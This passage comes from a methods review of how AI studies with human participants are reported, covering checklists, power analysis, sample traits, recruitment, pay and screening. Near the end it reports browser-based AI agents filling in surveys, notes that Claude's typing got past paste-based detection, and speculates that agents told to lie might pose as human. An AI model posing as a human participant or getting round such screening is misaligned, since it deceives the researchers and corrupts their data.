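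Ko and colleagues' strict scoring explains part of this. They split each item into questions and counted it as reported only if the authors had answered every question that applied. For the system's version, authors also had to say whether it was the same one as in earlier studies and whether it changed during the trial, so a report that only named the model precisely would fail. The item on poor-quality input has eight questions, including whether the researchers set a minimum standard of quality. Authors who tested a chatbot may not have thought of a patient's typed message as input that could be too poor to use, so the 0% reflects an item that fits chatbot studies poorly as well as careless reporting.

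It is hard to tell whether CONSORT-AI itself affected the reports, because only nine of the 74 cited it. Those nine reported data sharing and human-AI interaction better than the rest, but had the same serious technical gaps. Nine reports are too few to establish much, and authors who cite a reporting standard are probably more careful to begin with.

### Evidence from language technology

In 2020 and 2021, four language technology conferences required authors to complete a checklist on their models, data and code when submitting a paper. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 completed checklists. They could compare the answers on 10 of the items with 50 papers from 2018 that Dodge and others had earlier checked by hand. According to the authors' checklist answers, accepted papers reported eight of the 10 items more often than the 2018 papers had.

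Some of that rise is probably real, but the comparison may overstate it because a reader checked the 2018 papers, whereas authors reported the later figures on their own work. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, 38.8% of submissions in 2019 claimed to provide code, and the figure fell to 27.7% once at least one reviewer had checked. On the other hand, the 2018 rate may look better than it should because that sample contained only papers with experimental results, to which more of the items applied.

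Any rise soon levelled off. The share of authors answering "yes" hardly changed from one conference to the next, and Magnusson and colleagues concluded that reporting had stagnated. They also found signs of box-ticking. Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but papers with only "yes" answers fell below this trend. They suspect that authors who answered "yes" throughout did so because it was the quickest way to complete a compulsory form.

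Only one item dealt with people. Authors who reported new data had to say whether they had fully described the collection process, including the instructions to annotators. Of those it applied to, 86% said yes. Mei and colleagues read papers from 2024 and 2025 and found that only about half included the guidelines given to the judges. The two figures come from different papers and years, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that authors are quicker than readers to consider a description complete.

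The Responsible NLP checklist later replaced this form and added the participant questions. EMNLP 2025 published the completed checklists with its papers, and Jinnath and Zhao analysed all 3,214 (1,809 from the main conference and 1,405 from its companion track, Findings). Authors who answer "no" to a question that applies to them must explain why. The main conference checklists contained 2,074 such answers. The explanation was empty for 213 of them and had ten words or fewer for another 721, together about 45%.

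The percentage sounds worse than it is because it is a share of only the "no" answers that needed explaining. It comes to about one thin explanation for every two papers. Counting words is also a crude test. One of Jinnath and Zhao's examples of a proper explanation, that the artifacts are used with their original licence, has eight words in their version and would fail their own rule. A short answer can be perfectly adequate, as they acknowledge, but the 213 empty ones are harder to excuse.

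Some authors also contradicted themselves. For example, the checklist has a general question about whether a study used human annotators or participants, and only authors who answer yes should go on to the five detailed questions. Jinnath and Zhao counted a contradiction when someone answered no to the general question and then yes to a detailed one. In their summary they put the rate at 6% of all checklists, but their detailed count is 281 of 1,809 main-track papers (15.5%), and the rate for Findings is 18.1%. The 6% can't be derived from anything in the paper. The 15.5% figure is the better one to use because it comes with a breakdown by section of the checklist. In the section on participants, 77 papers (4.3%) contained a contradiction. Many of these may be slips on the general question rather than false claims about the study.

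Authors answered "yes" to the participant questions less than a third as often as to the others. The percentage covers all 1,809 papers, and many of them had no participants, so "not applicable" was the correct answer. The low percentage therefore doesn't show that authors reported their participants badly. A fair rate would count only the papers whose authors said they used annotators or other participants.

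### The case against long checklists

Critics of long checklists have three main complaints, and the developers of the standards accept much of what they say. The first is the amount of work. Belz and Thomson admit that HEDS takes time and effort, especially on first use. Kelly and colleagues expect smaller teams to struggle with their guidelines, which include registering the study in advance and recruiting enough people to compare subgroups. CONSORT becomes long once authors add the extensions. Ghosn, Boutron and Ravaud found in 2019 that the extensions covered most types of trial but "the potential workload for authors was high". A team with limited hours might do better to use them to share its data and instructions, from which readers could work out many of the checklist answers.

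Another complaint is that authors learn to satisfy the form. The rows of identical answers and the empty explanations show that some do.

The third is that usually nobody compares the form with the paper, which would be slow work. Authors who answer "yes" must name the section that contains the information, and Jinnath and Zhao found one checklist with more than 40 such references to fewer than five sections. They treat repeated references as a sign of laziness. That is too harsh as a general rule, because one good paragraph about participants can answer all five participant questions. But a reference to a long section leaves the reviewer to search it.

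Defenders of checklists have answers, with varying amounts of evidence. Belz and Thomson made as many HEDS questions as possible multiple-choice, so that researchers need not work out what to include and can easily compare studies. They say that the effort drops substantially with each use and is well worth it, but they offer no measurements. Multiple-choice questions are also the easiest kind to tick without thinking. HEDS makes this harder only where researchers must paste in the exact question that evaluators saw or link to a copy of the form. McCaslin and colleagues had the same worry when they wrote STREAM, so they replaced vague prompts, such as whether a report describes how the researchers developed a test, with specific ones, such as whether it gives the question writers' experience. They also wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were often enough.

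When researchers fill in a reporting form probably matters more than its format. Belz and Thomson want researchers to complete HEDS after finalizing the design and before collecting data, when they can still change the study in response to its questions. For example, a researcher asked how they chose the sample size can still calculate one before recruiting anyone. Filling in the form early also records details that might be lost when a student graduates. This is a good argument, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing teams that filled in the same form before their studies with teams that did so afterwards.

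The best evidence is for enforcement by editors, and it is only observational. It includes the Cochrane review and a finding from the SCORE programme, cited by Kelly and colleagues, that results were more reproducible in journals that required authors to share their data. Kelly and colleagues take this finding as support for the practices in their guidelines, but it supports only data sharing, since the SCORE researchers did not study the other requirements.

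Publishing completed checklists does not seem to be enough to make authors fill them in well. In 2023 Magnusson and colleagues recommended that conferences publish them so that authors would feel accountable. EMNLP 2025 did so, apparently with the authors' knowledge, but nearly half of the explanations were still thin or empty. Publication may have helped a little, but there is no set of unpublished checklists from the same year for comparison.

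Jinnath and Zhao propose that the software should refuse empty explanations and disable the detailed questions once an author says that the topic does not apply. That would prevent the contradictions with little effort, but only someone who reads the paper can catch a false "yes". Hopewell and colleagues recommend that trial authors submit a completed CONSORT checklist that states where in the manuscript each item appears, which at least makes the answers quicker to check.

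Reviewers have little time to check reports against a standard, so researchers are testing whether language models could do it. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, had models check reports of AI trials against CONSORT-AI. Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston (2026), in *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance*, gave the same 20 published trials to three models to see how much their verdicts differed. A model can check whether a report includes a statement about recruitment or missing data, but it can't tell from the report alone whether the statement is true.

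## How many people took part and who they were

A study has several participant counts. In the invented trial, the researchers assigned 150 people to conditions, 144 finished, and the analysis includes 140.

### From invitation to analysis

Researchers should start by stating how many people they approached, how many of those were eligible and how many agreed to take part. If 160 people applied for the invented trial and 150 got in, its result probably holds for most applicants. If 2,000 applied, readers need to know why the other 1,850 did not take part. After assignment, the report should give every count separately for each condition:

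| Stage | With the assistant | Without it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned at random | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Withdrew | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Completed | 73 | 71 | 144 |
| Excluded by the researchers | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Analysed | 71 | 69 | 140 |

Every exclusion also needs a stated reason, because some reasons apply to only one group. Secret chatbot use, for example, can disqualify people only in the unaided group, whereas a website crash can remove people from either group.

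The *CONSORT 2025 flow diagram* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers these stages in more detail, with separate counts of people who never received what their group was assigned, people who stopped partway and people with no final result. These can be different people. For example, someone in the assistant group might never open the assistant but still attempt all ten problems and get a score. If many people did this, the trial measured the effect of offering an assistant more than the effect of using one.

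Belz and Thomson's form, HEDS, leaves excluded people out of its total. Researchers can tick a box to show that they excluded people who failed quality checks, and describe the checks, but the form has no question about how many people failed. The total suits a form for repeating experiments, since a second laboratory needs to know how many people's ratings went into the original result. It doesn't help a reader judge whether the exclusions changed that result.

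*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports a study of how people in different countries respond to a chatbot. The final sample was 1,100 people, the target the researchers had registered in advance. They excluded 342 people who failed an attention check, 32 whose written answers showed they weren't paying attention, and 107 who failed the survey company's quality standards. If no one was excluded for more than one reason, that is 481 of 1,581 people, or 30%. The researchers also published the excluded people's conversations, so readers can see what the exclusions removed.

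*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), an online study of how people rank different explanations of automated decisions, started with 839 responses and analysed 698. One rule excluded everyone who gave the same answer to all five ranking questions. This removes careless participants, but it may also have removed some who sincerely preferred the same explanation every time. Readers can raise this objection only because the researchers published the rule and both totals.

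### What unequal loss can hide

Random assignment makes two groups comparable at the start. Losing participants can undo that, because people who drop out or break a rule seldom resemble those who stay. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* gives this as a main reason for reporting how participants moved through the study, because those excluded after assignment "are unlikely to be representative" of everyone in it.

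The unaided group in the invented trial lost six people. If they would have solved four fewer problems on average than the 69 who stayed, including them would lower the group's average by 6/75 × 4 = 0.32 problems. If the four people missing from the assistant group were typical of it, the assistant's benefit is then 0.32 problems larger than the published gap between the groups. But the six could also have been strong solvers who resented not getting the assistant, in which case the published gap is too large.

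A reader can also work out how much the missing people could have changed the result without guessing who left. Each would have scored between 0 and 10, so the six missing scores could move the unaided average across a range of 0.8 problems, and the four others could move the other average across 0.53. The gap for all 150 people therefore lies in a range 1.33 problems wide. The missing scores can't account for a published gap of three problems, but they might account for a gap of half a problem.

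Losing the same number of people from each group can still bias the comparison. If each group had lost five people, the table would look balanced, but the five might be weak solvers in one group and strong solvers in the other. Readers therefore need to know why each person left and, ideally, to see something the researchers measured before assignment, such as a short test score, for both those who left and those who stayed.

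### How many people are enough

None of the 284 papers that Mei and colleagues read had set its sample size with a power analysis. The calculation is short. For a comparison of two separate groups of equal size, the number of people in each group is

n = 2 (z for alpha + z for power)² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference the researchers want to be able to detect, in standard deviations. Alpha is the threshold below which a p-value counts as significant. The two z values, which are distances along the normal (bell-shaped) curve, are 1.96 for a two-sided alpha of 0.05 and 0.84 for 80% power.

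The formula follows from how much the gap between two averages varies by chance. The standard error of that gap, in standard deviations, is √(2/n). To count as significant, the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were that large, about half of trials would fall short. For 80% of trials to reach significance, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. So d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), and solving for n gives the formula.

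With d = 0.5, n is 2 × 2.80² / 0.25 = 62.7, rounded up to 63 people per group. Software that uses the t distribution gives 64. Some methodologists want a stricter alpha of 0.005, which raises the z-value for alpha to 2.81 and the group size to 107.

| Smallest effect to detect (d) | People per group, alpha 0.05 | People per group, alpha 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 107 |
| 0.3 | 175 | 296 |
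| 0.2 | 393 | 666 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people, which is why the choice of d matters far more than anything else in the calculation.

The formula also works backwards. The invented trial's groups of 71 and 69 count almost exactly as two groups of 70, and with 70 per group the smallest effect detectable at 80% power is about d = 0.47. If scores had a standard deviation of two problems, that would be nearly one problem out of ten. A true effect of 0.3 would reach significance only about 43% of the time, so a non-significant result from this trial would be weak evidence that the assistant is useless. The researchers could put all of this in a few lines:

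> We wanted 70 people per condition in the analysis, which gives 80% power to detect a difference of 0.47 standard deviations at a two-sided alpha of 0.05. We assigned 75 to each because we expected to lose about one in 15.

If a study's target effect size is d = 0.47, the report should explain why that target is sensible. The best reason is that a smaller benefit would not matter in practice. A small pilot study is a bad source for d. With ten people per group, an observed effect of 0.5 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about −0.4 to 1.4. Calculating power afterwards from the observed effect doesn't help either, because the result follows directly from the p-value and adds no information.

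A within-subject study needs a different sample-size formula because it compares people with themselves. If scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, detecting d = 0.5 takes about 32 people in total, compared with 126 across two separate groups. The size of this reduction depends on the correlation, so the report should state the value the researchers assumed.

Rating studies sample texts as well as people. Belz and Thomson believe that every evaluation should include a power analysis, but HEDS puts its question about power analysis under system outputs, not under evaluators. A study could therefore report ample power because it has 500 texts while relying on only three raters, and adding texts would not show whether three other raters would agree with them.

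### Why the usual number is not a target

Rong and colleagues advise choosing a sample size with something like a power analysis, because the right number depends on the design. Researchers sometimes justify their sample by pointing to other studies instead, but those vary widely in size. Between-subject studies of explainable AI recruit about 350 people without special expertise on average, according to Rong and colleagues, but one study in the field used 12 school students per condition and another used 1,250 people in five conditions. With two groups, 350 people in total would be more than enough to detect d = 0.5 but fewer than half the number needed to detect d = 0.2.

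A few very large studies pull up the average sample size. In *The methodology of studying fairness perceptions in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), van Berkel, Sarsenbayeva and Goncalves found that 283 studies of how people judge the fairness of AI had an average sample of 183 people but a median of 34. Many of the small studies were interviews or workshops, for which a power calculation makes little sense. The remote studies, mostly surveys and online tasks, had a median of 160 people, which is enough to detect an effect of about 0.44 standard deviations between two equal groups.

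Experts are too scarce for such numbers. Rong and colleagues cite a review of 73 sources on expertise, most of which had five or perhaps ten experts. With five people in each of two groups, the smallest detectable effect is about 1.8 standard deviations by the formula and larger by the exact calculation. Such a study can still be worth doing, particularly with a within-subject design. Researchers can honestly justify the sample size by explaining that no more experts were available, then stating what size of effect the study could and could not have detected.

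### Which traits to report

*Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) lists details that AI researchers should publish about human studies, including where they found people, how they sampled them and what they paid. The list omits the number of participants and their characteristics. Two reviews show that researchers often leave out the characteristics. One of them, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), gives figures for 121 studies of explanations.

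| Trait | Share of 283 fairness studies reporting it | Share of 121 explanation studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 64% | 46% |
| Age | 50% | 50% |
| Education | 24% | not counted |
| Race | 12% | not counted |
| Knowledge of the subject | not counted | 47% |
| Knowledge of AI | not counted | 28% |

The fairness figures are generous because van Berkel and colleagues counted a phrase like "a majority of participants" as reporting a trait. The low figure for knowledge of AI is the most worrying, since that trait is the most likely to affect how people use an AI system.

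A report should cover at least these:

- *Expertise in the task, and how the researchers established it.* "Expert" could mean a medical licence, ten years in a job or a ticked box. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends objective indicators, because most studies record only how much people think they know.
- *Experience with AI.* In the invented trial, somebody who uses a chatbot every day may get more out of the assistant than a beginner, or may find it harder to work without one.
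- *Language.* One study found native English speakers significantly more satisfied with voice assistants than non-native speakers.
- *Age and gender.* Other studies found that older people were less likely to trust AI, and that men were more likely than women to call automated decisions about loans and reoffending fair.
- *Country.* People should give the place where they live, since a recruitment website's home country shows little about its users.
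- *Any link to the researchers.* In HEDS, researchers must state whether they knew any participants beforehand and whether they took part themselves. In one experiment that van Berkel and colleagues cite, people's preference for a piece of technology rose 2.5-fold when they believed that the interviewer had made it.

*Diverse Humans and Human-AI Interaction* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021) collects findings on language, age and gender. These findings come from separate studies of different systems, so they show that such traits can matter but not how much they would matter elsewhere.

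An average is not enough for any of these. A mean age of 35 could describe a group of 35-year-olds or a mixture of students and pensioners. Belz and Thomson want numbers for each subgroup, and researchers should also give them for each condition. A table by condition shows whether chance put most of the experienced chatbot users in one group.

### Evidence that traits change results

Expertise has some of the clearest effects. Rong and colleagues describe a study by Paleja and colleagues in which explanations improved novices' performance and reduced experts'. A sample with equal numbers of both might have shown no effect, and a sample of students would have led to the wrong advice for professionals. Millecamp and colleagues, however, found no significant interaction between trust in a recommendation system and people's sense of control over their lives, enjoyment of thinking or confidence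 with technology.

Anderson and colleagues tested a different set of traits on a larger scale. They reused data from experiments in which people read descriptions of two imaginary AI products, one that followed a design guideline and one that broke it, and rated both from 1 to 7. They regrouped 1,016 participants by five "cognitive styles", including attitude to risk and confidence with computers. For one guideline, on showing information relevant to the user's current task, risk-averse people felt less certain than risk-tolerant people with both products. The gap was about 1.3 points for the product that broke the guideline and 1.7 for the one that followed it. With the product that broke another guideline, risk-averse people felt more in control than risk-tolerant people.

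Some difference appeared in 15 of the 16 experiments, but each experiment allowed 100 comparisons (five styles, ten rating questions and two products), and about five of those would come out significant by chance alone. Anderson and colleagues ran tests only where a plot suggested a difference, which does not solve this problem. The differences in certainty are more convincing because they survived a correction for multiple tests.

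If those gaps are real, they affect some conclusions more than others. Risk-averse people rated both products lower, so a second study with more of them would get lower scores for both, even if it confirmed which product people preferred.

Many studies test a product on people outside the group it is meant for. Salminen (2022), in *Who is in the sample?*, classified 725 user studies in information technology by whether the participants were real users, who belong to the target group, or surrogates, who do not. Of 422 studies of technology for a specific group, such as nurses or hikers, 244 used real users (57.8%, though the abstract gives 58.4%). Of the other 178, 124 used students. In robotics and AI, 11 of the 25 studies with a specific target group used surrogates.

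These figures show only how common surrogates are. Salminen acknowledges that earlier research disagrees on whether surrogates distort results. The classification also depends partly on judgement. For example, a study of a search engine counts as having real users even if every participant was a student, because the technology is for the general public. Salminen proposes that every report should state whether the technology has a target group, whether the participants belong to it and how the researchers sampled them. This would take two sentences and would at least make researchers defend their choice of participants.

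When real users are hard to find, Salminen suggests running the main study on, say, 200 surrogates and repeating it with 30 real users as a check. This is sensible, but with 15 real users in each of two conditions, the check would have 80% power only for effects of about one standard deviation or larger, so a null result would mean little.

### Samples from one country

Van Berkel and colleagues could not work out where the participants lived in 102 of the 283 studies they reviewed, even after assuming that people recruited on a campus lived in the university's country. Slightly more than half of the remaining studies had participants only in the United States. Two had participants from South America and none had participants from Africa. Three-quarters of the studies with a known location recruited in the first author's country, which suggests that convenience explains much of the pattern.

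Research on trust seems somewhat less geographically concentrated. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of how machines that seem unsettlingly humanlike affect trust, lists 16 studies with American participants, 15 with European participants (seven of them German) and 12 with Asian participants. It also lists none that recruited specifically in Africa or South America.

How much participants' nationality matters depends on the question. It probably has little effect on how fast people can click a button, but it can affect moral and social judgements. The Moral Machine experiment, in which people in 233 countries and territories judged how a self-driving car should behave in an unavoidable crash, found three broad clusters of countries with different preferences. The 2025 study of humanlike chatbots found that their effects on trust and engagement differed between countries,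 so a study in one country could have reached a conclusion that would not hold in another. Its researchers also reported that they had planned a Chinese sample but had to drop it because they could not get access to the AI model there, which explains a gap in the list of countries.

A sample from one country may not represent that country's population. Van Berkel and colleagues cite research showing that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, were younger, better educated and more liberal than Americans in general. McKee therefore wants reports to name the sampling method as well as the source. A panel built to match the population supports broader claims than volunteers who answered an advertisement, although it costs more.

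### Objections to demographic tables

A demographic table is of little use if its groups are too broad or it omits the characteristics that affect the results. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, for example, divides its participants into people aged 18 to 54 and people aged 55 or more, which puts a first-year student in the same group as a manager with 30 years' experience. A table of gender and age also does little to explain who benefits from an assistant if the benefit depends on skill.

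Most studies are too small for useful comparisons between the subgroups in such tables. If half of each group in the invented trial were experienced chatbot users, the smallest detectable difference between the assistant's effect on them and its effect on the others would be about 0.95 standard deviations, twice the figure for the main result. Detecting a difference of 0.47 would take four times as many people. Researchers who look for subgroup differences anyway will find some by chance.

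These are good reasons to put skill, experience with AI and language first and to keep the rest short, but weak ones for dropping age, gender and country altogether. A later researcher who pools 20 small trials may have enough people to see whether age matters, but only if each trial recorded it in a comparable way.

Privacy is a more serious objection. If a report gives the age, gender and years of experience of each of five radiologists at a named hospital, their colleagues can work out who each one is and how often each was wrong. The risk is greater for people who already face discrimination. McKee points out that testing whether an AI system treats such groups fairly means collecting data from their members, which exposes them to harm. In HEDS, researchers must declare whether they collected personal data and whether any of it belongs to the categories European law protects most strictly,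 such as ethnicity and health.

Researchers can usually describe the sample without making participants identifiable. They can report each trait in a separate table instead of combining traits, use age bands, and merge very small subgroups. They must then check that nobody can recover the original counts of merged subgroups by subtracting other reported numbers from the total. For radiologists, a range such as "8 to 25 years of experience" gives readers most of what they need, and other researchers can apply for the individual records under a confidentiality agreement.

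## How participants were recruited, paid and screened

People who accept an invitation to a study differ from people who ignore it, so two trials can get different results even when their participants match in age, skill and nationality. Readers can allow for this only if the report explains how the researchers found participants, what they offered them and whom they turned away.

| What to state | What a reader can infer | What readers may miss without it |
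|---|---|---|
| Source, such as an online panel, students, staff or a professional network | How practised the participants are at taking part in studies | That the "engineers" were the researchers' own students |
| Sampling method | Whether the result can describe a wider population | That a supposed cross-section was made up of volunteers |
| Wording of the advertisement | Whom the offer would appeal to | That it attracted people who already liked AI |
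| Eligibility rules | Which people the result does not cover | That the researchers admitted only people likely to do well |
| Dates | Which AI tools people already knew | That recruitment ran on until the result looked good |
| Pay and time taken | The hourly rate, and who would find it worthwhile | That low pay encouraged people to rush |
| Performance bonuses | What participants had a reason to maximise | That cheating paid |
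| Ties to the researchers | Whether participants might want to please them | That colleagues tested their own employer's product |
| Consent | What participants knew about the AI and about any recording | That they behaved naturally only because they didn't know |
| Ethics review | That someone outside the team considered the risks | That nobody did |

### How the terms shape the sample

If the invented trial had been advertised as "Try our new AI assistant", it would have attracted people who like such tools. Half of them would then have had to work without one, and some of that half would have left in annoyance or opened their own chatbot. An advertisement that read "Solve ten problems for $15" would have attracted different people.

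METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked 16 experienced software developers to list tasks they already wanted to do on their own projects (Becker, Rush et al., 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). A simulated coin flip then decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it.

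The researchers looked for developers through their professional networks, on two Reddit forums and among contributors to popular projects on GitHub. They excluded contributors found on GitHub who had made fewer than five changes in the previous three months. They advertised for developers with at least a year of professional experience and six months of actively maintaining the project, and offered $150 an hour for a minimum of 20 hours. Of the 51 developers who filled in an interest form, the researchers kept about 20, several of whom dropped out early for reasons unrelated to the study.

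This shows readers that the result applies to people who know a mature project very well, not to beginners or to programmers starting something new. The paper also reprints the advertisement with a correction. The original text said the researchers would slightly randomise the order of developers' tasks, but they did not, and they told the developers so before work began.

METR started a second trial in August 2025. METR (2026) warned the following February that the trial's results were unreliable, mainly because of who was willing to take part.

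| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Period | February to June 2025 | From August 2025 |
| Developers | 16 | 57, including 10 from the first trial |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 |
| Working time with AI (confidence interval) | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) | Returning developers: 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer). New developers: 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |

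More developers than before refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

The tasks developers withheld were probably those on which AI helps most, so METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound. Withholding even a small share of tasks can change the estimate a lot. Suppose developers withheld one task in ten, all tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI would have halved the time on the withheld ones. If the measured saving were 4%, the saving across all tasks would be 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 50% = 8.6%.

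METR attributes the refusals mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI and partly to the lower pay. Both changed between the trials, so we can't tell from the data how much each contributed. The new developers also came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. This may be why the estimate for them differs from the estimate for returning developers, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance.

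METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials and higher pay. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, but then even more of them might refuse, since half would have to give up AI entirely. The notice doesn't give the number of developers who declined. A trial with an unaided condition should report that number and the reasons people gave, because those who decline may be the people AI helps most.

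### Pay, ties, consent and ethics review

Readers can work out an hourly rate only if a paper reports both the payment and the time taken. McKee asks researchers to report the average time, the average pay and bonus, and the minimum hourly pay. McKee also cites a study in which the median worker on one popular platform earned about $2 an hour. HEDS, the form for human evaluations, has a question on whether participants received money, something else or nothing, but none on the amount. Pay can also be too high, because a generous fee may persuade people to accept a risk they would otherwise refuse, such as reading abusive text for hours.

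A report should describe any bonuses in a separate sentence. Becker and colleagues paid by the hour and gave no bonus for finished tasks, because a bonus might have led developers to split their work into smaller pieces or lower their standards. In the invented trial, paying a dollar for each correct answer might make everybody try harder, but it would also reward people in the unaided group for secretly asking a chatbot.

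Participants who work for the company that makes the AI system may want it to do well, and may find it hard to refuse an invitation from their employer. The researchers' students are in a similar position. Kelly and colleagues also raise the issue of ties between researchers and companies, and want reports to flag any support from a company whose product is under test, including free access to its model.

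A report should state what participants consented to. Kelly and colleagues recommend telling participants that AI is involved, how the researchers will process their data, and that the software will log what they do. McKee asks for the name of the ethics committee, its decision and the reference number. The name matters because some companies, including Google DeepMind, where McKee works, have their own committees, which readers may trust less than a university's.

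McKee also counted how many AI papers provide this information. McKee used a language model to identify which of 9,556 papers from NeurIPS and AAAI, another large AI conference, had collected new data from people.

| | Papers with participants | State ethics review | State consent | State pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021–2022 | 304 of 5,005 | 163 (53.6%) | 133 (43.8%) | 102 (33.6%) |
| AAAI 2021–2023 | 534 of 4,551 | 53 (9.9%) | 14 (2.6%) | 104 (19.5%) |
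| Both | 838 of 9,556 | 216 (25.8%) | 147 (17.5%) | 206 (24.6%) |

McKee calls the count exploratory. Spot checks removed a few papers that the model had wrongly included, but they would not have found papers it missed. The figures also cover only what the papers reported, and researchers probably obtained consent for some of the 520 AAAI papers that don't mention it.

NeurIPS may do better partly because of its checklist. According to *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment* (2023), the conference introduced a form in 2021 that asked authors whether they had included participants' instructions, any ethics approval, the estimated hourly wage and the total spent on participants. Even so, two-thirds of the NeurIPS papers with participants did not state pay. The newer wording, which *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reproduces, is vaguer and requests only "details about compensation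 (if any)". The guidance calls for at least the minimum wage in the country of the data collector, so a team in a low-wage country could follow it while paying participants elsewhere less than the legal minimum where those participants live.

The language technology papers from 2024 and 2025 that Mei and colleagues read also seldom mentioned pay or ethics review. The comparison with McKee's count is rough, because these papers came from one field and were read by people.

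### Screening and exclusion rules

A qualification test screens people before they are assigned to conditions, for example by checking that they have the necessary skill. It can't unbalance the groups because nobody has a condition yet, but it narrows the population to which the result applies. A report should therefore describe the test and give the pass mark and the number who failed.

Attention checks during the study are meant to catch participants who click without reading. A typical check is an instruction to choose "disagree" on a certain line. Removing participants who fail can unbalance the groups, particularly if one condition is more tiring than the other.

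Some people also take part twice or run several accounts. Researchers can check for this by looking for repeated or similar internet addresses. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran the same short survey on two panels and found that 40.8% of participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk had nearly the same address as someone else, compared with none on Prolific, a panel aimed at academic researchers. The Mechanical Turk result suggests that some participants were working together, but similar addresses are not proof, since colleagues in one office can share most of an address. A report should therefore state what counted as a duplicate.

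A report should say, above all, whether the researchers set each exclusion rule before they saw the data. If they can apply or ignore each of four rules, they can get 16 different samples from the same participants. A team that tries several and keeps the one with the clearest result can find an effect that isn't there, even without fabricating data. Kelly and colleagues want researchers to register the rules in advance, give a count and a reason for every exclusion, and repeat the analysis with the excluded people included. If an unforeseen problem arises, researchers should exclude people under a new rule and label it as new.

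### Participants who answer with AI

Online participants can now hand the whole task to a chatbot. Xu and Malkin recruited 250 Americans in July and August 2025 for a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded when people copied, pasted or switched to another tab. They flagged anyone who

- copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere,
- pasted text as many times as there were open questions, or
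- admitted to using AI.

In the basic five-minute survey, the researchers flagged 8% of participants on Prolific (four of 50) and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk (41 of 49). Both groups had met the same entry requirements, including an approval rate above 98% for past work, and the consent form had told them that the researchers would record their typing.

With only 50 people in the Prolific sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. Xu and Malkin also couldn't confirm who had used AI, and they devised their rules after inspecting the same responses, so the rules may work less well on new data. The rules would flag someone who writes their own answers in a separate document and pastes them in, but would miss someone who photographs the screen and retypes a chatbot's answer.

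Some older checks did poorly. Researchers often discard people who finish suspiciously fast, but the flagged participants took longer than the others (a median of about 10 minutes, compared with 6), though this difference could be due to chance. Simple open questions were more useful. When asked the shape of a red ball, 80% of flagged participants answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most of the others wrote "round" or "circle". No participant on Prolific admitted to using AI, although the copying and pasting rules had flagged several.

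Attempts to stop participants from using AI had mixed results. Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to agree not to use AI and flagged none of them for using it, but a drop from four to zero could easily be luck. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk led to useless answers from 29.4% of participants, and at least 27.5% still seemed to have used AI.

AI agents that operate a web browser may make detection harder. Xu and Malkin tested three in 270 attempts in February 2026. Gemini refused every time. Claude and Perplexity together completed 63 surveys and disclosed that they were AI in 61. Claude's typing triggered neither paste nor keyboard events, so a rule based on pasting would have missed it. Later agents, or agents whose users tell them to lie, may disclose that they are AI less often.

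Researchers handle suspected AI-generated answers differently, so two teams with identical data could publish different results. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. Of those 44, 56.8% excluded such answers, 27.3% kept them with a label, 25.0% analysed them separately and 13.6% kept them like any others (some did more than one). Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to answer the survey itself.

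Secret AI use is especially damaging in an uplift trial because it makes the unaided group resemble the aided group. Suppose the assistant in the invented trial adds three correct answers. If 8% of the unaided group secretly used an equally good chatbot, the measured gap would shrink by only 0.24 answers. At the rate on Mechanical Turk, it would shrink by 2.5, and readers would wrongly conclude that the assistant barely helps.

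A report on online participants should therefore disclose:

- what the researchers told people about using AI, and whether people had to agree to it;
- which signals they recorded, and the exact threshold for suspicion;
- whether they set that threshold before seeing the data;
- how many people they flagged in each condition, and what they did with them;
- whether the result changes when those people go back in;
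- which kinds of AI use their method would miss.

Publishing the exact screening rules helps future cheats evade them. Researchers who plan to reuse a rule could withhold its details until their last study ends, but they should still publish how many participants it excluded.

### The invented trial's recruitment paragraph

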